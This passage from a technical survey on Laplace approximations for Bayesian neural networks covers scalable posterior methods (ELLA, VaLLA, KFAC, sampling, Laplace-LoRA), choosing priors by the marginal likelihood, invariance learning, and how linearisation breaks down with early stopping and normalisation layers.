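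Deng and colleagues describe linearised Laplace as overfitting. As they fitted ELLA to more of CIFAR-10, the test NLL fell and then rose, and last-layer Laplace behaved the same way. They attribute this to a misspecified model, whose uncertainty vanishes too fast as data accumulate. The approximation may also be partly responsible, because both methods leave out directions in which the exact posterior keeps its prior variance. Their remedy is to stop adding training examples when the validation NLL starts to rise.

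In 2023, Ortega, Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato proposed VaLLA in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*. It summarises the data with M artificial inputs Z, called inducing points. The output variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, Z) (A⁻¹ + k(Z, Z))⁻¹ k(Z, x).

This is the exact formula with Z in place of the training inputs and a learned matrix A in place of their curvatures. An optimiser adjusts Z and A to bring the result close to the exact posterior, using small batches so that the computation per step does not depend on N. The mean stays at the trained network's output, which an ordinary sparse GP would not guarantee. Where the inducing points are uninformative, the variance returns to k(x, x) instead of falling to zero as in ELLA.

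In Ortega and colleagues' experiments, VaLLA gave better predictive distributions than ELLA in less total time. However, it needs an extra training run, and its variance stays too large wherever there are too few inducing points to represent the data.

### Keeping the directions of greatest curvature

One can also find a few important weight directions from the GGN matrix G itself, without storing it. The Lanczos algorithm finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying G by a vector v. Each product takes a forward-mode pass for J(x)v, a multiplication by Λ and a backward pass for J(x)ᵀΛJ(x)v, summed over the data. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) restricts the posterior to the d leading eigenvectors. The variance along each is 1/(Nλ + δ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the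 average curvature.

The data determine the directions of greatest curvature best, so these directions have the smallest posterior variance. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 1,000 examples and a network of 2,701 weights, 50 directions gave nominal 95% intervals that contained about 40% of held-out targets. Edeling and Coveney correct this by dropping the factor N, so that the whole dataset counts as one average example. With this change, three or four directions were enough for the intended coverage on a dataset of concrete strengths with a network of about a million weights.

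Their coverage test is a questionable guide, however, because the intervals include only the spread from the weights, while the targets are noisy. A correct posterior over the weights should shrink as data accumulate, until its intervals no longer cover noisy observations. Without the factor N, the spread from the weights has to account for the noise as well, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

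### Sampling without the matrix

Antorán Cabiscol avoids storing or inverting any large matrix by drawing samples from the posterior with stochastic gradient descent, the same kind of algorithm that trains the network. To draw one sample, take a random weight vector z₀ from the prior N(0, δ⁻¹I) and random noise εₙ from N(0, Λₙ⁻¹) for each example. Then find the z that minimises

½ Σₙ (J(xₙ)z − εₙ)ᵀ Λₙ (J(xₙ)z − εₙ) + (δ/2) ‖z − z₀‖².

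Setting the gradient to zero gives z = H⁻¹( Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀΛₙεₙ + δz₀ ), where H = G + δI as before. The vector in brackets is Gaussian with covariance H, so z has covariance H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹. This is the covariance of the Laplace-GGN posterior, and θ* + z is a sample from that posterior. With a softmax, Λₙ has no inverse, but one can draw Λₙεₙ directly as a Gaussian vector with covariance Λₙ.

Each gradient step needs only products with Jacobians, never a whole Jacobian, so a sample takes as much memory as the network. Predictions are made by adding J(x)z to the trained network's output for each sample z, applying the softmax and averaging the results. Antorán Cabiscol used the method on a residual network with 25 million weights trained on all of ImageNet, the first Bayesian inference at that scale that did not assume some weights to be independent. The thesis also applies the method to three-dimensional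 X-ray tomography and uses a linearised network to choose scanning angles, which improved the images at a lower radiation dose.

The remaining errors come from the optimiser and from the finite number of samples. With 64 samples, the estimate of a Gaussian variance has a standard error of about 18%. Gradient descent converges more slowly in directions of lower curvature. Starting from z₀ helps because the solution equals z₀ in directions where the data provide no information. Convergence is slowest in directions where the data provide a little information. Changing δ also changes the solution, so the optimiser has to run again, whereas KFAC only needs new divisors.

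### Why the two views stop agreeing

The weight-space and function-space calculations of the posterior agree only when both are exact. KFAC ignores the covariance between layers, and using a subset of examples discards most of the data, so the two approximations can err in opposite directions even though they start from the same model.

The table compares the methods for the network of ten million weights. The KFAC entries assume ten layers with 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices, and the last-layer entries assume 512 features. The last column assumes the same prior precision throughout.

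| Method | Memory for the posterior | Output variance against the exact linearised model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, in weights | 400 TB | the same |
| Exact, in functions | 1 TB, plus Jacobians | the same |
| Diagonal | 40 MB | too large or too small |
| KFAC | 80 MB | too large or too small |
| Last layer | 105 MB | never larger |
| Subnetwork of 10,000 weights | 400 MB | never larger |
| Subset of 3,200 examples | 0.4 GB, plus Jacobians | never smaller |
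| ELLA with 20 directions | 0.8 GB | never larger |
| 64 posterior samples | 2.6 GB | correct on average, if the optimiser converges |

In the two-weight network, the exact variance at x = 1 is 0.8. The diagonal approximation gives 1.33, and KFAC gives the same value because each weight is its own layer. Treating only the outgoing weight b as uncertain gives 0.67. ELLA with one direction gives exactly 0.8, because every Jacobian of this network is a multiple of (1, 1).

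### Software

Most users apply these methods through laplace, the PyTorch library of Daxberger and colleagues. Deng and colleagues used it for their baselines and found that on ImageNet all of the library's linearised variants ran out of memory or took too long to fit.

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) built *laplax*, a newer library for the numerical computing framework JAX, around products of the curvature matrix with vectors, so a researcher can swap one approximation for another. It offers full, diagonal and low-rank approximations but had no KFAC of its own at its release. Computing the diagonal takes one such product per weight, which is impractical for ten million weights. Immer and colleagues computed their diagonal and KFAC approximations with BackPACK, a PyTorch package that extracts them during the backward pass without forming Jacobians.

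Weber and colleagues also compared the versions on a small regression problem, fitting noisy samples of a sine wave using a three-layer network with 50 hidden units. They tuned the prior precision and the noise variance by gradient descent on the NLL.

| Posterior | NLL, linearised network | NLL, original network |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, full covariance | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| All weights, full covariance | 0.51 | 3.44 |
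| All weights, low rank | 0.50 | 2.87 |
| All weights, diagonal | 2.58 | 2.50 |

The two columns should agree in the first row, because the network is already linear in its last-layer weights. The gap of 0.09 in that row therefore shows roughly how much sampling and tuning affect the numbers. The three good results with the linearised network differ from each other by less than this. The diagonal approximation does worse by far more than 0.09, as does the original network with any posterior over all the weights.

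### Large pretrained networks

Post-hoc methods suit pretrained models because they don't change the training, but they usually compute a posterior for only a small part of the model. ELLA is an early exception, since its 20 directions involve all the weights. For ViT-B, an image transformer with about 86 million weights, it reduced the ECE on ImageNet from 0.039 to 0.022, but the NLL only from 0.700 to 0.695. On residual networks for ImageNet, it also improved calibration and left the NLL almost unchanged.

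In 2026, Edeling and Coveney applied their low-rank posterior to a pretrained language model for molecules, a recurrent network of about 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas as strings of characters. They estimated the curvature from 2,000 of the 1.25 million strings. The leading direction agreed closely with one computed from 10,000 strings, although one run with 3,000 strings gave a very different direction, probably because the Lanczos algorithm had failed to converge. They sampled weights for the original network without linearising it. Without weight uncertainty, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. With three directions, the number was 8,732 under the standard posterior and 4,435 under the version without the factor N. Removing N had widened the regression intervals, but here it moved the sampled weights outside the region where the generator works.

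For large language models, the posterior is usually computed over the weights of an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices and training only those thin matrices. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Laplace-LoRA puts a Laplace posterior on the adapter weights alone. Edeling and Coveney report that it improves the calibration of fine-tuned models, which are often overconfident, and lowers their NLL.

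Even this small part can be too large for a full covariance. A model with 64 such adapters has 4.2 million uncertain weights, and storing their covariance would take 70 terabytes, so an adapter posterior also needs KFAC or another approximation. Because the pretrained weights stay fixed, the posterior includes only the uncertainty about the adapter weights that remains after fitting the fine-tuning data.

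## Choosing the prior with the marginal likelihood

Every method for computing the posterior takes the prior precision δ as given, and the error bars depend heavily on its value, because directions the data do not determine keep the prior variance, 1/δ. One experiment in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) has 80 observations and a network with 2,701 weights, so there are at least 2,621 such directions. Suppose the Jacobian at a new input has a component orthogonal to the training Jacobians with squared length 4. The standard deviation of the linearised output there is at least 2 if δ = 1, and at least 0.2 if δ = 100. Changing δ after training does not change the network's own outputs, so its training error cannot be used to choose δ.

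Most of the experiments described so far choose δ with validation data. This takes examples away from training, and a grid search is impractical with more than a few hyperparameters. Ten candidate values for each of 20 layers would require 10²⁰ training runs. MacKay instead used the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which needs only the training data.

### What the evidence rewards

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence as the probability of generating the training data with weights drawn from the prior. The probabilities of all possible datasets add up to one, so a model that can generate many different datasets must give each of them a low probability.

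They illustrate this with two models of data that lie on a straight line. One is w₁x and the other is the 100-term polynomial w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₀₀x¹⁰⁰, where every weight has a standard normal prior. Both can fit the data. But at x = 1 the linear model's output has variance 1 and the polynomial's has variance 100, so a noise-free observation of y = 1 has density 0.24 under the linear model and 0.04 under the polynomial.

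The chain rule of probability gives another reading:

p(D) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) …

The evidence is high if the model predicts each example well from the examples before it. If δ is too small, the early predictions are so spread out that no target gets much probability. If δ is too large, the weights stay near their prior mean and the predictions remain confidently wrong for longer.

### Fit minus a log-determinant

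The Laplace approximation in the first section gave an approximate evidence, whose logarithm is

log p(D | θ*) + log p(θ*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H.

With the GGN matrix, H = G + δI. The log density of the prior is (P/2) log δ − (P/2) log 2π − (δ/2)‖θ*‖². The terms with 2π cancel, and the factor of δ moves into the determinant:

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | θ*) − (δ/2)‖θ*‖² − ½ log det(I + G/δ).

The first two terms are the objective that training with weight decay maximises. The determinant is a product over the eigenvalues gᵢ of G, so the last term is −½ Σᵢ log(1 + gᵢ/δ). Along eigenvector i the prior variance is 1/δ and the posterior variance is 1/(gᵢ + δ). Each eigenvector therefore contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the prior one. The product of these ratios is the Occam factor. A direction that the data do not inform has gᵢ = 0 and contributes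 nothing to the last term, so the evidence does not penalise extra weights as such.

Raising δ increases the penalty on the weights and shrinks the determinant term. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero, with θ* and G fixed, gives the balance:

δ‖θ*‖² = Σᵢ gᵢ/(gᵢ + δ).

Each direction contributes almost 1 to the sum if gᵢ is much larger than δ and almost 0 if gᵢ is much smaller, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. The best prior variance, 1/δ, is the squared length of the trained weight vector divided by this sum.

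For the two-weight network with δ = 0.5, the log-likelihood at a = b = 1 is −1.044 and the weight penalty is 0.5. The eigenvalues of G are 2 and 0, so the determinant term is ½ log 5 = 0.805. The log evidence is −1.044 − 0.5 − 0.805 ≈ −2.35.

### The same number from the Gaussian process

In regression, the GP gives the targets y a joint Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance M = K + σ²I, so the evidence is simply the density of y. In the example, it is the density of 1.5 under a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 5:

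−½ log(2π × 5) − 2.5²/(2 × 5) = −1.724 − 0.625 ≈ −2.35.

The two calculations agree for any network at its MAP estimate. The residuals there are r = M⁻¹(y − m), the errors on the training targets are σ²r, and the stationarity condition is δθ* = Jᵀr. Twice the sum of the misfit and the weight penalty is then

σ²rᵀr + rᵀKr = rᵀMr = (y − m)ᵀM⁻¹(y − m),

which is the quadratic term in the Gaussian density. The determinants also match, because det(I + AB) = det(I + BA) for any two matrices of compatible shapes. Applied to G/δ = δ⁻¹JᵀLJ, this gives

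det(I + G/δ) = det(I + KL).

The identity does not require inverting L, so it also holds for the softmax, where L is singular. One can compute the determinant of either the P by P matrix on the left or the NC by NC matrix on the right, whichever is smaller.

For classification, Immer starts with the evidence of the regression model with the Gaussian surrogate likelihood and adds a correction for each example. The correction is the log-likelihood of the label at θ* minus its log density under the surrogate, which is zero in regression.

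*Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) derives the same closed form for a general linear model with Gaussian noise, so the formula is not specific to neural networks. The paper uses it to set one prior scale per block of parameters, replacing a screening procedure that ran simulations for each candidate. Computing the posterior already produces every quantity in the formula.

### Tests on small problems

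Khan and colleagues tested the evidence of their GP on a synthetic regression problem with 100 examples, most of them far from x = 0. They trained a network of 20 tanh units with a range of δ values. The training error kept falling as δ decreased, while the test error was lowest at an intermediate value. The log evidence, which uses only training data, peaked close to that value with both Laplace and variational posteriors.

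Khan and colleagues repeated the test on the UCI Red Wine dataset (1,599 examples), using small tanh networks and 20 random splits. They varied δ, the noise level and the network width one at a time, holding the others fixed. In each case, the value with the highest evidence gave a low test error. This is an easy test because it does not show whether the evidence can identify a good combination of hyperparameters. They also noted that larger networks still needed checking.

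Immer varied the prior parameter δ and the noise variance σ² together on a one-dimensional regression problem with 150 examples, using a five-layer network with 2,676 weights. The marginal likelihood was highest at δ = 0.63 and σ² = 0.1, which is close to the data's true noise variance of 0.09. The same region also gave the best log-likelihood on 1,000 test points.

### Tuning the prior during training

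These experiments train a separate network for each candidate value. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, adjust the hyperparameters within a single training run instead. They give each layer l its own prior precision δ_l and alternate between two kinds of update:

1. Train the weights for some epochs on likelihood times prior, with the current precisions.
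2. Approximate the GGN matrix at the current weights and compute the log evidence.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K gradient steps on the log evidence with respect to the precisions, and if needed the noise variance or a softmax temperature.
4. Return to step 1.

On image data they ran steps 2 and 3 every ten epochs with K = 100. The formula assumes that the weights are a MAP estimate, which is not true during training, but the procedure was stable in practice.

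Step 3 takes little computation with KFAC, which has one Kronecker product Q ⊗ W per layer. If the factors of layer l have eigenvalues qᵢ and wⱼ, the determinant is

det(G + S0⁻¹) ≈ ∏_l ∏_ij ( qᵢwⱼ + δ_l ).

All K steps can reuse the same eigenvalues. Training took about twice as long as an ordinary run, which is the time cross-validation would need to try two settings. For a residual network, the method tuned about 400 hyperparameters at once.

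Damping, the shortcut for adding the prior to KFAC, makes results much worse here. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it lowered the estimated log evidence from −0.97 to −4.23 per example and the accuracy from 80.5% to 76.4%. Diagonal approximations give poor posteriors but were good enough for choosing the prior precisions of convolutional networks.

Immer and colleagues compared the method with published results on eight UCI regression datasets, for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table shows test NLL (lower is better) for the four datasets with the largest differences.

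| Dataset | MAP, cross-validation | Linearised Laplace, cross-validation | MAP, evidence with full GGN | MAP, evidence with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Naval | −5.75 | −6.40 | −6.93 | −6.88 |
| Kin8nm | −1.09 | −1.23 | −1.14 | −1.13 |
| Yacht | 2.30 | 1.01 | 5.89 | 1.48 |

A single network tuned by evidence matched or beat the cross-validated Bayesian predictions on six of the eight datasets. Averaging over weights did little to improve the tuned networks further, so the advantage comes from better regularisation and a better noise estimate. On Yacht, however, the most accurate determinant gave by far the worst result, with a standard error of 1.25, so a few splits probably went badly wrong.

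On images, the gains were larger for harder datasets.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, baseline (%) | NLL, baseline | Accuracy, evidence (%) | NLL, evidence | Log evidence per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1 | 0.347 | 89.8 | 0.305 | −0.468 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.4 | 0.258 | 92.1 | 0.233 | −0.401 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4 | 0.680 | 80.5 | 0.644 | −0.967 |
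| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.7 | 1.060 | 86.1 | 0.595 | −0.717 |

The baseline in the first three rows is cross-validation. The residual network shows the biggest improvement in the table, but its baseline is a setting from earlier work rather than cross-validation.

One can also use the evidence only after training. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) keeps the trained weights and the curvature fixed and uses the evidence to choose the last layer's prior precision. This changes the error bars but not the point predictions. The online method changes the network itself, because the precisions also set the weight decay.

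### Comparing architectures

The last column of the table ranks the networks in the same order as their accuracy, with convolutional above fully connected and residual above plain convolutional. Immer and colleagues tested this agreement on a larger scale. For each of three datasets, they trained about 40 networks with the online method, using a diagonal approximation, and ranked them by final evidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where widths ranged from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110, the rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97%. Extra width raised the evidence more reliably than extra depth.

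On Fashion-MNIST the correlation was 69%. Immer and colleagues suggest that the marginal likelihood was often highest for a much smaller network that was only slightly less accurate. That network might suit someone with limited computer memory, but it does not give the best predictions.

*Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) writes the evidence of each architecture as a function of the prior scale and the noise scale, then applies Laplace's method a second time to average over these scales instead of fixing them at their best values. An architecture that does well only for a narrow range of these scales therefore scores lower.

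### Learning invariances

In many image tasks, the label does not change when the image is shifted or rotated. Practitioners build in this invariance with data augmentation, where they train on randomly transformed copies of the images. They choose the transformations by trial and error. They cannot use the training loss to choose, because requiring invariance restricts the network and so never improves its fit to the training data.

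We can use the marginal likelihood, or evidence, to choose whether the prior should be invariant to rotation. Suppose a GP with mean zero and variance 1 models the outputs for an image and a rotated copy of it, with noise variance 0.1, and both targets are 1. If the model treats the two outputs as independent, the log evidence is −2.84. If it treats them as identical, the log evidence is −1.53, because the first target predicts the second. If the targets are instead 1 and −1, the log evidence stays at −2.84 for the independent model but falls to −11.06 for the invariant one.

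Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, apply this to deep networks. They average the network's output over random transformations of the input,

f̂(x; θ, η) = average of f(g(x, ε; η), θ) over random ε,

where g transforms the image and the six numbers in η set the ranges of horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and shearing. At η = 0 nothing moves. The Jacobian of f̂ is the average of the Jacobians at the transformed inputs, so η enters both the fit and the determinant, and gradient ascent on the log evidence can adjust it while the weights train.

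The derivative of the determinant term requires

∂ log det H/∂η = tr( H⁻¹ ∂H/∂η ).

Ordinary automatic differentiation would need several terabytes to store the intermediate results of a whole pass over the data. Immer and colleagues instead use two passes. In the first, they add up H and invert it without recording anything for differentiation. In the second, they differentiate each batch's contribution to H and multiply it by the stored inverse, so the memory needed depends on the batch size. They also extend KFAC to f̂ by replacing the average of Kronecker products over transformations with a product of averages.

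Starting from η = 0, the method found the correct type and amount of invariance on rotated, shifted or scaled versions of MNIST. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a residual network. Augerino, an earlier method, adds a term to the training loss that rewards wider transformations.

| Method | Original images (%) | Randomly rotated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No invariance | 74.1 | 54.2 |
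| Augerino | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Evidence | 84.2 | 79.5 |

With a wide residual network on the original images, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.0%, compared with 87.7% for Augerino. On the rotated images, the network with learned invariance needed a tenth of the data to match the one without it.

The method does not always identify the transformation that produced the data. On scaled CIFAR-10 images it sometimes learned shifts instead, perhaps because it chooses the ranges of horizontal and vertical scaling independently, while the images were scaled equally in both directions. It is also more sensitive to the choice of approximation than tuning prior precisions is, and diagonal approximations gave worse results.

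### Whether the evidence predicts generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence is the wrong criterion for choosing a network, because it measures how well the prior predicts the training data rather than how well the posterior predicts new data. The two differ because the evidence includes the predictions for the first few training examples, which the model makes after seeing little or no data.

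Two models can make almost identical predictions and still have very different marginal likelihoods. Suppose 100 measurements of one unknown quantity have noise variance 1 and an average of 1. Model A has a zero-mean prior with precision 1, and model B has one with precision 10⁻⁶. Their posterior means are 0.990 and 1.000, and both posterior variances are about 0.01, so they predict the next measurement almost identically. But the log marginal likelihood of model A is higher by 6.4, a factor of about 600 in the marginal likelihood. In a conference poster, Lotfi and colleagues make the same point about models with identical predictive distributions.

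Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m factors from the chain-rule product and scores the model only on the rest. If the first ten measurements in the example also average 1, leaving them out reduces the difference between the models from 6.4 to 0.002. They found that the conditional version tracks test performance better across a range of dataset sizes, and that the ordinary marginal likelihood sometimes correlated negatively with the test performance of trained networks. They concluded that the Laplace estimate of the ordinary marginal likelihood is not well suited to architecture search.

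*A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, an ICLR blog track post, questions how applicable and effective the conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning. The accompanying poster, *Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023), points out that Occam's razor and Bayesian model selection both minimise information but are ambiguous once there are several data points. They could mean minimising the total surprise over the whole dataset, which the evidence measures, or only the surprise of the next example, which test loss measures.

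The objection is weaker against the method of Immer and colleagues than against evidence with an arbitrary prior, because they tune the prior before comparing networks. After tuning, models A and B would both have a precision close to 1, and the spurious preference would disappear. Fortuin (2026), who co-wrote the papers on online tuning and on invariance, made the related claim in a workshop talk that every practical definition of simplicity is relative to a prior or a way of representing the model.

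The 97% correlation is still less reassuring than it looks, because it covers networks of very different quality. Many crude measures could distinguish a network of width 2 from one of width 64. Choosing between close competitors is harder, and the result on Fashion-MNIST suggests that the evidence is less reliable for such choices. The two sides agree on invariances. Lotfi and colleagues list learning constraints, including symmetries such as rotation, among the strengths of the evidence.

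### Estimates from a single peak

The Laplace estimate also covers only one peak of the posterior. In regression, it is exact for the linearised model but can differ from the marginal likelihood of the original network.

The two-weight network shows how this can reverse a ranking. A very large δ holds both weights at zero, so the log evidence is that of y = 1.5 under pure noise, −2.04. The Laplace-GGN estimate for δ = 0.5 was lower, at −2.35, so choosing δ by this estimate would switch the network off. Integrating numerically over both weights of the original network gives −1.98 for δ = 0.5, which is higher than −2.04. The estimate leaves out the equal peak at a = b = −1. Including it would add log 2 and give −1.66, which ranks the priors correctly but is too high.

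The estimate can also differ between weights that give the same function. For example, doubling the incoming weights of a rectified linear unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but can change the estimate. In the two-weight example, a = 2 and b = 0.5 give the same function as a = b = 1. With the weights fixed, the best δ is 0.41 at a = b = 1 and 0.22 at a = 2, b = 0.5, and the log evidence at the best δ drops from −2.34 to −3.02.

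Pal and Rai measured the effect on real networks in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*. They rescaled one trained Fashion-MNIST network in 20 random ways and refitted the prior precision each time. The chosen precision varied by a factor of four, and some predicted probabilities changed by as much as 0.26. They then compared two CIFAR-10 networks with widths 64 and 128. The narrower network had the higher evidence when both had balanced weights. When they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one weakly, both at random, the wider network had the higher evidence in all 400 comparisons.

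Their remedy is to rescale every hidden unit to a standard form before fitting the posterior. For a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have lengths s and t, the condition is

s^(1−γ) = t^γ,

where γ = 0.5 makes the two lengths equal, and the evidence itself chooses γ. Every rescaled copy then gives the same evidence, precision and error bars. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a KFAC posterior, this cut the ECE from 0.248 to 0.130 and the NLL from 0.877 to 0.734.

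Training to the exact optimum with weight decay would avoid much of the problem without this step. Rescaling changes the penalty on the weights but not the likelihood, so a true MAP estimate already has the smallest weights among its rescaled copies. In practice, networks come close to this to different degrees. Pal and Rai treated only the last layer as uncertain in residual networks on CIFAR-100. The trained weights were already nearly balanced, and the standard form did not improve the predictions.

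## Where the linearisation breaks down

The formulas for the posterior and the evidence assume that θ* is a MAP estimate, but modern training rarely ends at one. Practitioners train with noisy minibatch gradients and usually stop when the validation error stops improving, whether or not the gradient has reached zero.

### Training that stops short of a minimum

At θ* the network and the linearised model share the same gradient of the regularised loss (the negative log joint):

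δθ* − Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ rₙ.

A smooth function has zero gradient at every minimum, so if the vector above is not zero, θ* is not a stationary point of the network's loss and minimises neither that loss nor the linearised one. Antorán, Janz and colleagues prove this in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* and show how it affects the evidence. Laplace's method drops the gradient term from its expansion, a step that is valid only at a stationary point.

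Changing δ causes this problem even in a fully converged network, because it changes the loss and so moves the minimum. MacKay retrained his networks after each update of the prior. Retraining a modern network takes too long, so users tend to update δ once and keep the old weights.

The resulting error can be large because the evidence contains the penalty −(δ/2)‖θ*‖². Only weight decay shrinks the weights in directions that the data do not determine, and it acts slowly. If training stops early, the weights can still be too large in those directions, and maximising the evidence then gives a small δ and wide error bars. On a one-dimensional regression problem with a network of 2,600 weights, Antorán and colleagues got error bars larger than the standard deviation of the targets.

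Their remedy keeps the network's features and changes only how one sets the prior:

1. Train the network and compute J and G at the final weights θ*.
2. Minimise the linearised loss for the current δ. Call the solution μ.
3. Maximise the evidence over δ, with ‖μ‖² in place of ‖θ*‖².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both settle.
5. Predict with the trained network's output as the mean, and compute the error bars from J, G and the final δ.

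Step 2 is the same convex problem that Immer and colleagues solve to refine the posterior. Keeping J at θ* is also justified when the last layer is fully connected, because that layer's inputs are then among the Jacobian features, which makes the trained network's output a linear combination of the features. The error bars can then be interpreted as uncertainty about that output.

Suppose training of the two-weight network a·b·x stopped at a = 2, b = 0.5 (θ*). The network computes the right function there, but the gradient is not zero. With δ = 0.5, the linear model's optimum μ is a ≈ 0.26, b ≈ 1.05, and its squared length is 1.18, compared with 4.25 for θ*. The evidence formula gives −3.23 at θ* and −2.37 at μ. The value at μ is the linear model's exact log evidence.

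For their tests, Antorán and colleagues mostly used networks of at most 46,000 weights, the largest for which they could compute the full curvature matrix on one graphics processor. The methods they compared have identical mean predictions, so any difference in test NLL comes from the error bars. These are results with a single δ for the whole network:

| Network and task | NLL, evidence at θ* | NLL, evidence at μ |
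|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 |
| Residual network, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.017 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.793 |

The predictions under the two versions of the evidence moved further apart as the number of training steps grew, even for a network without normalisation layers. Computing G only at θ*, without recomputing it at μ, and leaving the biases out of the Jacobian both did little harm by comparison.

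### Weights whose scale is arbitrary

Many networks have no MAP estimate, so training cannot reach one. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, divides each hidden unit's activations by their standard deviation over a batch of examples. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c > 0 therefore leaves the normalised activations unchanged, because it multiplies both the activations and their standard deviation by c. Layer and group normalisation allow the same rescaling for other groups of weights.

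Let θ″ be the normalised weights and θ′ the rest. The networks with weights (θ′, cθ″) and (θ′, θ″) compute the same function for any c > 0. Reducing c therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged but lowers the penalty (δ/2)(‖θ′‖² + c²‖θ″‖²). The regularised loss has no minimum, because a smaller c always lowers it and c = 0 would mean dividing by zero. The linearised loss still has a minimum because it is strictly convex.

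In practice the optimiser's settings determine c. The data term of the loss is constant along θ″, so its gradient g is perpendicular to θ″, and every step of size η lengthens the vector. Weight decay with factor λ shortens it. After one step the squared length is

(1 − ηλ)²‖θ″‖² + η²‖g‖²,

and the two effects balance near ‖θ″‖² = η‖g‖²/(2λ). Since g itself shrinks as 1/‖θ″‖, the length grows as the fourth root of the learning rate. A learning rate 16 times larger roughly doubles it.

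The error bars change with the length. Multiplying θ″ by c divides its Jacobian entries by c, so the prior variance of an output becomes

(1/δ) ( ‖J′(x)‖² + ‖J″(x)‖²/c² ).

If both squared norms are 1, the variance is 2/δ at c = 1 and 101/δ at c = 0.1, even though the function is the same. Retuning a single δ cannot fix this, because δ scales both terms equally.

Giving θ″ its own precision, separate from that of the other weights, makes the error bars independent of c. Suppose δ″ is the best precision for θ″ at c = 1. At any other c, the precision δ″/c² gives the same kernel. The linear model's optimum for these weights becomes cμ″, so the penalty (δ″/c²)·c²‖μ″‖² is also the same. The block of G for θ″ shrinks by 1/c² as well, which leaves the determinant term unchanged. Maximising the evidence therefore gives δ″/c². Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate precision for every normalised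 group, in practice one per layer. This improved the U-Net's NLL further, from −1.793 to −2.240, and made a modest difference for normalised classifiers.

Normalisation also simplifies the linear model. Suppose the last layer is fully connected and all other weights are normalised. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so their part of J(x)θ* equals the network's output, and the normalised weights' part is zero. Therefore J(x)θ* = f(x, θ*), the offset is zero and the linearised network is J(x)θ. Its GP has prior mean zero, whereas an unnormalised network with L layers of rectified linear units and no biases has prior mean −(L − 1) f(x, θ*). Using the simplified form directly makes step 2 faster and more stable.

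The largest test applies these ideas together to ResNet-50, a residual network with 23 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with a KFAC posterior. FixUp is a way to train residual networks without normalisation.

| Test NLL | Batch norm, one δ | Batch norm, δ per layer | FixUp, one δ | FixUp, δ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at θ* | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.412 | 0.360 |
| Evidence at μ | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.249 | 0.193 |
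| Evidence at μ, simplified form | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.096 |

Most of the improvement comes from evaluating the evidence at μ instead of θ*, and using separate precisions makes little difference with batch normalisation. The simplified form also improved the FixUp network, where J(x)θ* does not equal the output. The derivation cannot explain that gain, so part of the benefit in the last row probably comes from something else, such as easier optimisation.

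### Rescaled weights and the kernel

Networks without normalisation have a similar freedom, but it involves pairs of weights. The two-weight network has the Jacobian (bx, ax), so with δ = 0.5 its kernel is 2(a² + b²)xx′. The kernel is 4xx′ at a = b = 1, 8.5xx′ at a = 2, b = 0.5, and about 200xx′ at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the function is x in all three cases.

In a network of rectified linear units, the weights of every hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. Let a diagonal matrix D describe such a rescaling, from θ to Dθ. By the chain rule, the Jacobian J becomes J D⁻¹ and the GGN matrix G becomes D⁻¹GD⁻¹. The kernel J S0 Jᵀ stays the same if the prior covariance S0 changes to D S0 D. The usual prior covariance δ⁻¹I is fixed, so the kernel generally changes.

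*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the same point about measures of a minimum's sharpness. The determinant of the Hessian depends on the choice of coordinates unless one also transforms the metric, the matrix that defines lengths in weight space. In the evidence, the prior precision takes the place of the metric.

Pal and Rai work out the consequences exactly for a regression network with one rectified unit, b·max(0, ax), and positive weights and inputs. With q = a² + b² and κ = Σₙ xₙ²/σ², the evidence at fixed weights is highest at

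δ = ½ ( −κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ) ).

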